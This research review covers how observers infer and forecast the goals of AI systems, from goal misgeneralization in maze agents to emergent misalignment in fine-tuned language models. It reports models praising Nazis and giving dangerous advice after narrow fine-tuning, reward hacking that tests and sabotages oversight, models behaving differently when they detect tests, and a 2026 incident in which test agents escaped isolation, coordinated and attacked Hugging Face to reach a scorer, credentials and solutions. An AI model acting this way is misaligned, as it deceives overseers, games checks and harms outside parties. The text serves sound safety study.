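Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach one kind of object in small random mazes, then let them choose between two objects. Each training maze was an eight-by-eight grid containing a goal, such as a red cross. Reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the episode, and every other step subtracted 0.1. They trained one agent on each of twelve goals, which combined three colours with four shapes. They then trained eight copies of each agent on a second goal, with a different red or black object for each copy. Including the original twelve, there were 108 agents.

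For the tests, Brown and Young added a colour, green, and two shapes that had not appeared in these agents' training, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They ran each agent through 100 mazes with every pair and counted how often it reached each object first, and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

These agents had never had to choose between two objects, so their choices could easily have been erratic. To find out, Brown and Young borrowed the Elo system, which rates chess players. It gives each object a score *V* for a particular agent, and the scores fix how often that agent should choose object A over object B:

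$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}$$

This kind of consistency is demanding because an agent that chooses crosses over rings by 3 to 1, and rings over diamonds by 3 to 1, must choose crosses over diamonds by 9 to 1. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in each remaining pair. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were right 89.73 per cent of the time across 298 agents, including 190 additional agents that trained with a worthless second object, or distractor, in the maze.

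So the agents' preferences were fairly coherent outside the training distribution, and attributing preferences to them made it possible to forecast their choices. But the choices used to fit those preferences also came from outside the training distribution. Each object belongs to 23 pairs, and on average about 17 of these were used for fitting, so a forecast about green rings and red crosses drew on many earlier choices involving each object. The result is good evidence that observers can predict an agent's choices between new combinations of objects after watching it choose among those objects, but not that they can do so after seeing the agent only in training.

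### From a training sequence to a forecast

Knowing what an agent had trained on helped predict its preferences. The agents tended to pursue objects that shared a feature with their training goal, and shape usually counted for more than colour. For example, the agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects. There were exceptions, such as the agent trained on red diamonds, which strongly preferred red objects and was only weakly drawn to diamonds. Of the individual features, crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

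An agent trained first on blue diamonds and then on red crosses kept strong preferences for blue things and for diamonds, although the second stage of training contained neither. Its latest goal alone would therefore not have predicted its behaviour.

The first goal also affected what an agent learned from the second. An agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses had a much weaker preference for crosses than one trained on red crosses alone. This is probably because it already went to red objects, which also earned the reward in the second stage, so it had little need to learn the new shape. When two goals shared a feature, reversing their order could change the agent's final preferences considerably.

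To turn these patterns into forecasts, Brown and Young propose a method they call latent policy gradients. It represents an agent by a list *w* of ten numbers, where the agent's network has 4.8 million parameters. An object is a list φ of ones and zeros that marks its colour and shape, and its value to the agent is

$$v=\phi\cdot Sw$$

The table *S*, which is the same for every agent, determines how readily agents learn each feature and how much learning about one feature affects others. The method simulates training by repeatedly adjusting *w* to make the simulated agent more likely to reach its goal. An extra term, weighted by a number τ, keeps the agent from becoming certain to reach it. A second stage starts from the *w* that the first stage produced.

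If *w* starts at zero and the agent trains on a single goal *g* until *w* stops changing, the value of any other object φ′ works out as

$$v(\phi')=\frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\phi'\cdot SS^{T}\phi_g}{\phi_g\cdot SS^{T}\phi_g}$$

Based on the published table, an agent trained on red crosses should value a blue cross about 63 per cent as much as a red cross, and a red diamond about 29 per cent as much. It should therefore usually choose the blue cross over the red diamond.

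The method has 57 adjustable numbers, which Brown and Young fitted to the agents' measured preferences. After fitting to all the agents, it predicted the preferred object correctly in 87.71 per cent of cases, again excluding near-ties, or 79.03 per cent if one ignores the episodes in which the agent reached neither object. A version that used only the last training goal was right in 77.28 and 71.69 per cent of cases respectively. These figures are for the same agents used for the fit, so they overstate how well the method would do on new ones.

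Brown and Young report a loss for unseen training sequences. This loss measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed ones, so a perfect forecast would score zero.

| Agents used for fitting | Agents predicted | Latent policy gradients | Last goal only | Equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | The same agents | 0.151 | 0.204 | 0.368 |
| Three quarters of the training sequences | The remaining quarter | 0.153 | 0.207 | 0.368 |
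| Those with one training goal | Those with two | 0.185 | 0.264 | 0.378 |
| Those without distractors | Those with distractors | 0.154 | 0.190 | 0.366 |

The third row is the most impressive result. The method used data from agents with one training goal to predict the preferences of agents with two, and its loss was roughly half that of a forecast that gives every outcome an equal chance. A version that ignored the order of the two goals did nearly as well, with a loss of 0.202, so the order seems to matter less overall than the individual examples suggest.

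This comes close to the premise Shah asked for, since it yields a forecast for an agent nobody has watched. But the premise came from watching other agents in the same tests. The table has an entry for green only because Brown and Young had seen many agents choose or ignore green things, and it has none for purple. The training sequence was new to the method, but the setting was not. An observer could have forecast the CoinRun agent's behaviour this way only if somebody had already moved the coin for similar agents.

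The toy-maze experiments covered only one network design, one training algorithm and at most two stages of training. The method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, which suits objects that the experimenters built from a short list of colours and shapes. Few real choices have such a list, so someone forecasting a more complex system would have to work out which features matter before fitting a model. Brown and Young placed objects at random, so they could not have found a preference for a particular place, which was the proxy in CoinRun and the first cheese maze. They hope eventually to understand how several stages of training shape the values of the most advanced AI systems, and present their method as a foundation for that work.

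### Colour, shape and the random seed

The finding that shape usually outweighs colour seems to conflict with the earlier maze experiment, in which an agent trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had already studied that preference in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) by training more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze.

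They noticed that the original test was partly biased against shape, because the game shrinks its picture to 64 by 64 pixels before passing it to the agent, which made the line vanish about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. They drew new objects that stayed visible, gave them pure colours, and cut the maze to five by five squares with no dead ends. A training run then took about 40 minutes of graphics processor time instead of 40 hours, so they could repeat it many times.

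One hundred agents trained on the yellow line differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training mazes. Most still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Several had no preference, although they found their way through the maze just as well.

When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. They attribute this to the network receiving colour as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either. An agent that relies on the red grid will detect a yellow gem but not a green line, while one that relies on the green grid can detect both and may then choose the line, whose shape is familiar.

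They checked this by offering agents a red line and a green line on plain black backgrounds. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. How an agent chose between those two lines accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how agents chose between the yellow gem and the red line. So "it goes to yellow things", which had predicted the original agent's choices well, describes many of these agents only loosely. The agents were following brightness in one grid, and which grid they learned to follow was arbitrary. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned the shape.

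This makes the conflict with Brown and Young much smaller. Their result is an average over particular shapes and colours, and their fitted table ranks red and blue above diamonds. The mazes' appearance may also have mattered. Black objects were visible in Brown and Young's mazes, so the floor can't have been black. If it was white, a red cross and a blue cross would both have appeared as dark crosses in the green grid, and an agent using that grid could have followed the cross whether it was red or blue. Neither paper tests this. A forecaster who had concluded from one paper that agents generally prefer colour, or generally prefer shape, would have made wrong predictions about the other's mazes. A usable claim about inductive bias has to specify the network and how the objects appear in its input.

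Chance also limits how well training history predicts behaviour. To look for rare outcomes, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, again varying only the seed. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than an agent acting at random when it had to choose between lines of certain colours. Someone who knows everything about the training procedure except the seed can therefore predict what most agents will do, but may be wrong about a particular agent.

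Brown and Young trained each of their agents with only one seed. They argue that the many symmetrical training sequences make up for this, which is reasonable for averages. But for a single agent, nobody can tell how much of the remaining error comes from the method and how much from luck in training.

### What minimax-regret training guarantees

The regret-based training that Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose comes with a guarantee about new levels. In symbols, the regret of policy π in level θ is its shortfall from the best possible return there:

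$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

Minimax-regret training tries to make the highest regret in any level as low as possible. Their main theorem says that if a policy comes within ε of achieving this, then for every distribution Λ over the levels in the specified space

$$V(\pi;\Lambda)\ \ge\ \max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\Lambda)-\varepsilon$$

Assuming the policy can see which level it is in, some policy behaves optimally in every level and so has zero regret. A policy within ε of that one has a regret of at most ε in its worst level. Its average regret under any distribution of levels can't be higher than its regret in the worst level, so it is also at most ε.

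Ordinary training offers no such protection, since it can produce a policy that always pursues the proxy when distinguishing levels are rare. By a companion theorem, if distinguishing levels make up a share β of deployment, such a policy's average return in deployment can fall more than β*C* short of the best possible, where *C* is the margin that defines a distinguishing level. A minimax-regret policy with an ε of 0.01 could fall no more than 0.01 short of the best possible return in any level, averaged over repeated runs.

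They compared the methods in three gridworlds: the familiar maze with cheese in the corner, one with cheese that usually sat on a dish, and one with keys and chests. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.001 to 10 per cent. Ordinary training produced goal misgeneralization until that share reached about 10 per cent in the corner and keys tasks, and 1 per cent in the dish task. With a share of 1 per cent, all the regret-based methods led to the intended behaviour in the corner task.

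How well the regret-based methods worked depended on the adversary that chose the training levels. The best adversary could make new levels by editing old ones, and it used an algorithm that solved each level to find the highest possible return. Policies trained with it were highly robust in all three tasks whenever training included any distinguishing levels. Such an algorithm is seldom available outside simple games. When the same adversary had to estimate the highest possible return from the best score any earlier policy had achieved in a level, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys task. Policies rarely reach high scores by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimated regret in those levels was probably low. If training did not already include distinguishing levels, the adversary could find them only if its edits could create them.

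The guarantee applies to changes in how often each level occurs, within a space of levels the designers specified. If that space includes levels with cheese in any position, a policy that meets the theorem's condition will get the cheese wherever it is, even if training usually put it in the corner. The theorem doesn't cover levels with objects from outside the space. An observer also has to know that training succeeded, and the only direct evidence is that nobody can find a level where the policy has high regret. Getting that evidence requires another search for distinguishing settings, this time with the policy fixed.

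### Inside a maze-solving network

An observer who can't rely on how similar networks usually turn out can examine what a particular network computes. Mini and colleagues did this with one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to steer a mouse to cheese in a maze. Before examining its inner workings, they looked for patterns in its behaviour in the roughly 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the top right corner diverged.

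The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. Mini and colleagues raised the accuracy to 82.4 per cent with a statistical model that used only three distances. The mouse was more likely to get the cheese when it was near the top right corner, and when it was near the square where the paths diverged, measured both along the path and in a straight line.

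The effect of straight-line distance is surprising, because if the mouse's goal were just to reach the cheese as soon as possible, its behaviour should depend on how many steps away the cheese was, not on how close it looked across a wall. Mini and colleagues conclude that visual closeness to the cheese activates the mouse's pursuit of it. Peli, who did the team's statistics, found only weak evidence for the effect of straight-line distance in a more thorough analysis of earlier results, but strong evidence for the effects of path distance and of the cheese's distance from the corner. The findings were mostly consistent across more than a dozen other networks trained with cheese regions of different sizes.

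According to Mini and colleagues, the network pursues several goals, and the situation determines which one. This describes the behaviour better than "it seeks cheese" or "it seeks the corner", though in some mazes the mouse reached neither. But they fitted their statistical model to mazes outside the training distribution, so it has the same limitation as Brown and Young's preference scores. The model is also wrong in more than one maze out of six.

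Halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. Eleven of these channels had high values at the cheese's location. To test whether the network used them to locate the cheese, the researchers replaced these channels' values with ones recorded in a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at the decision point changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affected behaviour mainly, but not entirely, through the cheese's location.

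They could also steer the mouse by editing one channel. Changing just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers to a high value often sent the mouse towards the corresponding part of the maze, even when the real cheese was elsewhere. This worked less well for targets far from the route to the top right corner. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers had not found.

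A second technique was to record the network's activity with and without cheese in a maze and take the difference. Subtracting the resulting vector made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar "top right" vector drew the mouse towards that corner, but subtracting it did not push the mouse away. If these vectors measured how much the mouse wanted each thing, one would expect both adding and subtracting them to change its behaviour.

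Mini and colleagues describe the eleven channels as representations of a goal, but they look at least as much like a representation of where the cheese is. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as removing the cheese from view. In the terms of the intentional stance, the researchers may have changed the mouse's beliefs but not its desires. A forecaster who knew that the network tracks cheese anywhere in the maze could rule out one explanation for the mouse's trips to the corner, that it fails to notice cheese in unfamiliar places. But they still wouldn't know how strongly nearby cheese attracts the mouse compared with the corner, which determines where it goes.

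Many of the predictions tested by the interventions came true, but most were about what the mouse would do after someone altered its network, rather than what an unaltered mouse would do in a new kind of maze. Evidence from inside a network can also mislead. In CoinRun, evidence from the critic suggested that the agent's goal was the end wall, but the agent ran through it. Mini and colleagues could check their interpretation of the channels against behaviour in mazes where the cheese had moved, which an observer with access only to training mazes could not have done.

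### Forecasts made before the results

Behaviour can easily seem unsurprising once someone has explained it. Alexander Turner, who supervised the study and posts online as TurnTrout, tried to prevent this in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* by asking readers for forecasts before the team published its findings. Readers knew where the cheese had been in training, what earned reward, the network's design, and that the agent was a known case of goal misgeneralization.

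Several readers correctly predicted the general pattern, that the mouse would head for the top right unless the cheese was close enough to draw it away. One reasoned that because the network applies the same filters to every part of the picture, a rule such as "go to the cheese when it is near" should be easiest to learn in a form that works anywhere, even if training only required it in one corner. The same reader expected straight-line distance to matter more than distance along the path. This reader had already talked to the team about its results and admitted that this might have helped the forecast. Others reached similar conclusions without mentioning any contact with the team.

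Another reader gave a probability of 90 per cent or slightly more, depending on the distance measure, that cheese nearer the corner would attract the mouse more. The same reader gave just over 70 per cent that cheese nearer the decision point would do so. Both forecasts agree with what Mini and colleagues found, and distance from the corner was the best single predictor of the three.

Readers agreed much less about the network's inner workings. One put the chance that it had a single goal it planned towards at 80 per cent, two put it at 10 per cent and another at half a per cent. Part of the disagreement was about words, since one reader answered that the chance of finding "several contextually activated goals" depended on the definition. Readers also gave anywhere from a 1 to a 40 per cent chance that changing at most one activation in 10,000 could send the mouse to a range of places in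 at least three quarters of mazes. The single-number edit was well within that limit and often worked, but it could not send the mouse everywhere, so the score for these forecasts depends on what counts as a range of places.

These forecasts are better evidence for Shah's suggestion than explanations people thought of afterwards. Readers combined facts about the training and the network with a view about what such networks learn easily, and some correctly predicted behaviour they had not seen. For the most part, they could predict only the direction of each effect. They could not have worked out from those facts that the mouse would reach the cheese in 71.4 per cent of the mazes where it had to choose, and a developer deciding whether to use such a policy would need a figure of that kind.

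One commenter suggested that forecasters should also write down what they would expect if an assumption were true and if it were false. Otherwise, someone whose forecast fails can blame whichever assumption they care about least. For example, a reader might expect the mouse to ignore distant cheese because it was after the corner. If the mouse went to the cheese, the reader could decide that it had wanted cheese all along and had better eyesight than expected.

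## Goals attributed to language models and how far they carry over

Agents trained in small mazes can group objects in ways an observer would not guess, such as by their brightness in one colour channel. Language models learn first from human-written text, so they may group things more as people do. If so, a goal that is simple to state in English might also be simple for the model, and an observer would have more reason to expect it to carry over to new situations. Human text also describes people pursuing the same goal in many circumstances.

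### The interpretationist case

Interpretationists, including Dennett, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, judge such an explanation by its accuracy, power and tractability. An explanation is powerful if it makes predictions in many circumstances that can be specified independently, and tractable if those predictions are easy to derive. The claim that an apple falls because it wants to is tractable but not powerful, since nobody can say independently when the apple will want to fall. Explaining a person's behaviour by their desire for coffee is more powerful, because the desire also implies that they won't want more after several cups and may want some again tomorrow.

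Suppose someone tells a language model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks what Lu is like. The model might answer that Lu does research, teaches students and reads French. Crediting the model with the belief that Lu is a historian of France, and with some general beliefs about such historians, makes this answer much easier to predict. The model's training data and weights could also explain the answer, but nobody could derive it from them in practice.

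The explanation can still hold if the model makes some errors. If the model says without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, an observer can still use the attributed belief to predict that it will say Lu's office is in Cambridge. But if its answers about Lu contradicted each other enough, the belief would no longer explain them. If this happened on every subject, interpretationists would deny that the model had any beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald do not specify how much inconsistency is too much.

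Their examples support attributing beliefs to models better than attributing goals. They cite models' partial success at solving maths problems, tracking the things a text mentions, and reasoning about social situations, all of which depend mainly on what a model takes to be true. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask more directly whether models have stable dispositions to act. Some of their best evidence comes from coding agents, which break a task into parts, write and test code, and change their plans when something fails. An interpretationist can naturally describe such an agent as wanting to meet the user's specification.

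One of Goldstein and Levinstein's reservations about this description is that the goal comes from the user's instructions. That may matter for whether the agent has desires of its own, but it helps a forecaster, who can read the instructions. If a user asks an agent to fix a bug, the forecaster can predict that it will try. Prediction is harder when the instructions leave something open, such as whether the agent may delete a failing test. The agent's training, the developer's standing instructions and the user's requests all affect what it does then, and Goldstein and Levinstein see no clear ranking among them.

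They consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs and desires. A slight change in the wording of a question can change a model's behaviour a great deal, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by many means. They suggest two replies:

- Each conversation produces a different agent with its own goals. A model that plays chess with you today wants to win, and has no interest in the poetry it wrote yesterday.
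- The model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and pursues it differently in different conversations. When its statements conflict, it may be saying things it doesn't believe.

The first reply supports forecasts within a conversation but gives no reason to expect the same goal in the next one. The second could support forecasts across conversations, but only if the observer can predict what would please each user, since otherwise almost any answer fits.

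Goldstein and Levinstein also describe a study by Mei and colleagues (2024) that used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. After playing the responder, ChatGPT-3 tended to make higher offers as the proposer, while ChatGPT-4's offers stayed the same. ChatGPT-4 did ask for less as a responder after it had been the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein see this as a sign that the models can reason about other players. However, someone who had measured a model's preferences when it had not played before could have mispredicted them in a game it played after taking the other role. Goldstein and Levinstein call for more research on how models' strategies change with the prompt.

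### Insecure code and answers about other subjects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found a case in which changing one kind of behaviour in a model also changed many others. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a small specialised dataset. It contained 6,000 requests for help with Python code, paired with answers that had security flaws. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about the flaws.

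When the researchers then asked the model about subjects unrelated to code, it sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Betley's team named this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the researchers trained the model on secure code, or when the users in the training examples said they wanted insecure code for educational purposes.

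"It writes insecure code" fits the fine-tuning data perfectly but predicts no change on other subjects. "It gives incorrect answers" predicts bad medical advice but not praise for Nazis. "It acts like someone who wishes people harm" predicts both. It also fits the educational control, since a well-meaning teacher might write insecure code for a student who asked for it. But this explanation is easy to think of after seeing the results, so it needs tests on behaviour that nobody had seen when it was proposed.

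Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) ran something close to such a test at OpenAI, reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They wrote training sets of questions and answers in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Each field had one set with correct answers, one with obviously wrong answers and one with subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned models on these sets, gave each model 44 prompts, and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical.

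Training on any of the sets of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, while training on the correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. The subtly wrong answers produced slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones, which were often cartoonish. Models trained on the cartoonish answers gave absurd responses more often, and the grading excluded these as incoherent. If models take on characters, the subtle errors could suggest someone deceptive and the cartoonish ones someone who is joking.

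Wang and colleagues got the same effect with reinforcement learning. They rewarded o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, for inaccurate responses in four fields. A reward is only a number, so it carries much less information than thousands of written examples. Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. In their reasoning, some of the resulting models referred to a character other than ChatGPT, such as a "bad boy" persona.

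Saying that a model wishes people harm correctly predicts the direction of the change in its behaviour, but would usually be wrong about a single answer. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that 4.75 per cent of answers were misaligned in one experiment and 21.4 per cent in another. Expecting harm from every answer would have been wrong more often than expecting it from none. The attribution is more useful as a claim that misaligned answers have become more likely.

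### Characters learned from text

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) explains these results in terms of personas. Models learn patterns of behaviour from their training text and can act like different types of people, some of them careless or misleading. On this account, fine-tuning on bad answers makes one such character more prominent, along with its other habits. An observer would then have a reason to extend an attribution to new subjects, because the habits already occurred together in the training text.

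Wang and colleagues looked for these characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. From 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after fine-tuning, tested what each one did, and found ten that strongly affected misalignment. Unlike the vectors in the maze network, the most effective feature, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, worked in both directions. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

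A single character doesn't explain everything, however. OpenAI's later study, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, looked at the features whose activity fell most after fine-tuning. Strengthening some of these restored good behaviour, but weakening many of the most effective ones in the original model did little to make it misaligned. So the fine-tuned models seem to have lost some of the helpful assistant's traits as well as gaining some of the villain's.

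In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found features that controlled misalignment in four open-weight models, then searched a million web documents for the ones most closely connected with those features. They repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on these documents did not reliably make them misaligned, but fine-tuning them on artificial questions and answers with the same content did. Models may learn a character from human text, but they seem to adopt it mainly when they are trained to give that character's answers.

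The training method also affects whether a misaligned persona emerges. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that low-rank fine-tuning, which adjusts a small number of added parameters, brought out the persona in a 32-billion-parameter model. Full fine-tuning on the same data, from the same starting weights, did not. Blocking a persona direction during one low-rank run cut misalignment from 4.75 to 1.6 per cent, compared with 4.4 per cent for a random direction. Yet steering a full fine-tuning run away from the persona raised misalignment from about 24 to about 51 per cent. Somebody who knew only that the persona caused misalignment would probably have predicted a fall. Perhaps training had to push harder towards the persona to fit the data, and the push remained after the steering stopped.

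Some measurements of a model's internal activity do help with forecasts. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature sometimes became more active before they could see any misalignment in a model's answers. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activity on the evaluation questions before the narrow fine-tuning, and found that this could predict how well aligned its answers to them would be afterwards. This is useful because the misalignment affects some questions much more than others. As with Brown and Young's maze agents, though, researchers have to collect results from fine-tuned models before they can fit a predictor.

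### The same questions with a different cue

The persona account would support broad forecasts if a fine-tuned model had the same character in every conversation, but Dubiński and colleagues found models whose character varied. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. When fish dishes made up 20 per cent of the recipes, the model gave no misaligned answers to eight general questions, each asked 100 times. This result gives about 95 per cent confidence that the rate of misaligned answers to questions like those was below 0.4 per cent.

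The researchers then changed the questions to mention fish or the sea. The model gave misaligned answers 4.3 per cent of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7 per cent of the time when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip. It gave none when the user was bored on a road trip. Someone who had described the model as "it poisons fish recipes" would not have predicted the harmful answers about the fishing trip, and someone who had described it as "it wishes people harm" would have predicted some about the road trip as well.

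This model's behaviour resembles the switching goals modelled on Goodman's "grue", but here the training data provide a specific reason to expect a switch, because the recipes were safe except for those involving fish, which were poisonous. An observer who had read the recipes could have guessed that questions about fish were worth testing, but someone who had seen only the model's answers to general questions would have had no reason to test them.

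In a second experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed Betley's insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the same eight questions both plainly and with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Share of insecure code in the mix | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, Python string | GPT-4.1, plain | GPT-4.1, Python string |
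|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4 | 22.3 | Below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 90% | Below 0.4 | 25.0 | Below 2.1 | 43.3 |

One of the questions offers to grant the model a wish, which is a common way to ask about preferences. The wish a model expresses in plain conversation can be a poor guide to the one it expresses when it has to format its answer as code. As the share of insecure code rose, GPT-4o's misalignment on this question fell over part of the range, although the average over all the questions went up. An observer who used the average to forecast answers to this question could have got the direction of the change wrong.

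Further training on harmless examples can suppress misalignment on standard questions without removing it. Wang and colleagues had reported that 200 such examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 10,000 helpful, harmless and honest examples after the insecure code. The models could then pass the standard questions but still give misaligned answers to prompts with cues from the code. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational control dataset, which had seemed not to cause misalignment, also gave misaligned answers when prompts contained cues from the training examples, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes.

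*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts doubt on quick fixes for misalignment for a different reason. In its experiments, a few good examples at first seemed to remove misalignment almost immediately, but this effect depended largely on the length of the responses in the training data. Once the researchers equalised the lengths while preserving the meaning, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. The paper suggests that some emergent misalignment may reflect surface features of the data and the choice of evaluation rather than a stable change in the model. This is hard to reconcile with a persona that works in several models and many fields, but a model could have such a persona while superficial cues affect when it uses it.

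### Permission to cheat

The persona account also suggests a way to stop reward hacking from leading to other bad behaviour. Reward hacking means getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the task is scored, for example by making the tests pass without fixing the code. If a developer tells the model during training that hacking is allowed, a model that hacks is following instructions and is less like a cheat. This is called inoculation prompting, and Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) describe its use in training Anthropic's production models.

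The effects of reward hacking seem to depend on the setting. When Wang and colleagues trained a model that hacked real coding tasks, they found no broad misalignment, but the model became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues found a model that remained misaligned in some contexts after further training on human feedback. Someone who tested that model only where the feedback had worked would have attributed much better goals to it than it showed elsewhere.

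Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation prompting on three datasets, and it prevented misalignment on the standard questions in all of them. But the inoculation prompt itself later triggered misaligned answers, and so did innocent prompts with a similar form, even some with the opposite meaning. If the model were acting on the permission, an instruction with the opposite meaning should have made it behave well. The model seems to have learned partly from the form of the prompt, so the permission explanation fails to predict its behaviour when a prompt has a similar form but a different meaning. Training a model on answers it had produced itself generally weakened these triggers, as did including written reasoning, but neither removed them.

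### When a model can tell that it is in a test

None of the general questions mentioned fish, so the fish-recipe model passed them without needing to detect a test. A model that can detect tests creates a harder problem, because it may treat every situation used to infer its goal differently from real use. The results would then fit "it behaves well" and "it behaves well only when it detects a test" equally well.

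A simple calculation shows how far off a forecast could be. Suppose that a model misbehaves at a rate *m* when it takes a situation to be real, and never when it takes it to be a test. It recognises a share *r* of tests and mistakes a share *f* of real situations for tests. The rates of misbehaviour are then

$$\text{in tests: }(1-r)\,m,\qquad\text{in real use: }(1-f)\,m$$

If *m* is 1 per cent, *r* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.1, the model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 tests but in nine of every 1,000 real situations. The observer can't work out *r* or *m* from the number of test failures alone. A low number might mean that the model seldom misbehaves or that it is good at spotting tests.

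Making tests more realistic should lower *r*. If the failure rate then rises, the observer has some evidence that recognition was hiding misbehaviour, though the new tests may also have offered more temptation. The observer can also read the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested. These give only a lower limit on how often the model recognises a test, since it could recognise one without writing that down. A model can also mention a test without changing its behaviour in response, so the observer should compare the model's behaviour with and without the cues that reveal the test.

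Recognising a test can make a model behave worse. An agent whose goal is a high score may cheat when it knows it is being scored, yet behave well in real use, where nothing scores it. To predict whether tests make a model look better or worse than it is in real use, the observer needs to know the model's goal, which the tests were supposed to reveal.

### Rival motives in the Hugging Face incident

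In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on a set of computer-security tasks called ExploitGym. It meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines why they did it. METR, which studies the capabilities and behaviour of AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research and had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.

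Many of the agents had, by accident, been given tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. The agents also believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them if they had found the answer by a forbidden method. The investigators used other AI agents to label the motives that 100 of the original agents expressed when they joined the attack, allowing more than one motive per agent. The table gives five of the seven categories and adds what each motive would predict if it were the agent's only motive.

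| Motive expressed | Agents out of 100 | What it would predict next |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 | The agent loses interest once it knows how the scoring works |
| Solutions to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 | It uses a solution as soon as it finds one, and doesn't care how the scorer works |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 | It keeps collecting access that its own task doesn't require |
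| An assignment from another agent | 25 | It stops when that agent withdraws the assignment |
| Helping other agents | 21 | It keeps working for them when its own task is finished or hopeless |

When the analysis picked a single main motive for each agent, about 60 per cent were mostly trying to understand the scorer and about 30 per cent were mostly seeking solutions or records. METR concludes that the attack was primarily an attempt to understand the scorer rather than to steal answers. The two motives were often hard to separate, since an agent might want the records of other attempts to see how the scorer had judged them. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully.

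Both motives could also serve the further goal of passing the agent's own task. That goal explains why one agent dropped an experiment that would have helped the others, after estimating that the experiment was too likely to spoil the agent's own result. It doesn't easily explain why agents freely shared discoveries that brought them no clear benefit, or why some ran experiments that were likely to end their own chances. The agents that ran these experiments often thought they had already failed, so they may have seen little to lose. One still had a very large budget when others persuaded it to give up its run, but it reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero".

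An agent with a solvable task and a clean record would be a better test. If it cared only about its own score, it should refuse to risk that score for its peers. If it also cared about them, it should sometimes accept the risk, and more readily when the benefit to them was large. If it was only obeying them, it should accept whether or not the experiment was likely to help anyone.

The agents' beliefs matter here as much as their goals. OpenAI had not set up the check they feared, and the agents already had a way to produce answers that would have passed. If somebody had told them this and they had believed it, an agent that wanted only to pass should have submitted its answer and stopped. One that was gathering access for its own sake should have carried on, and one that wanted to help the others should have told them.

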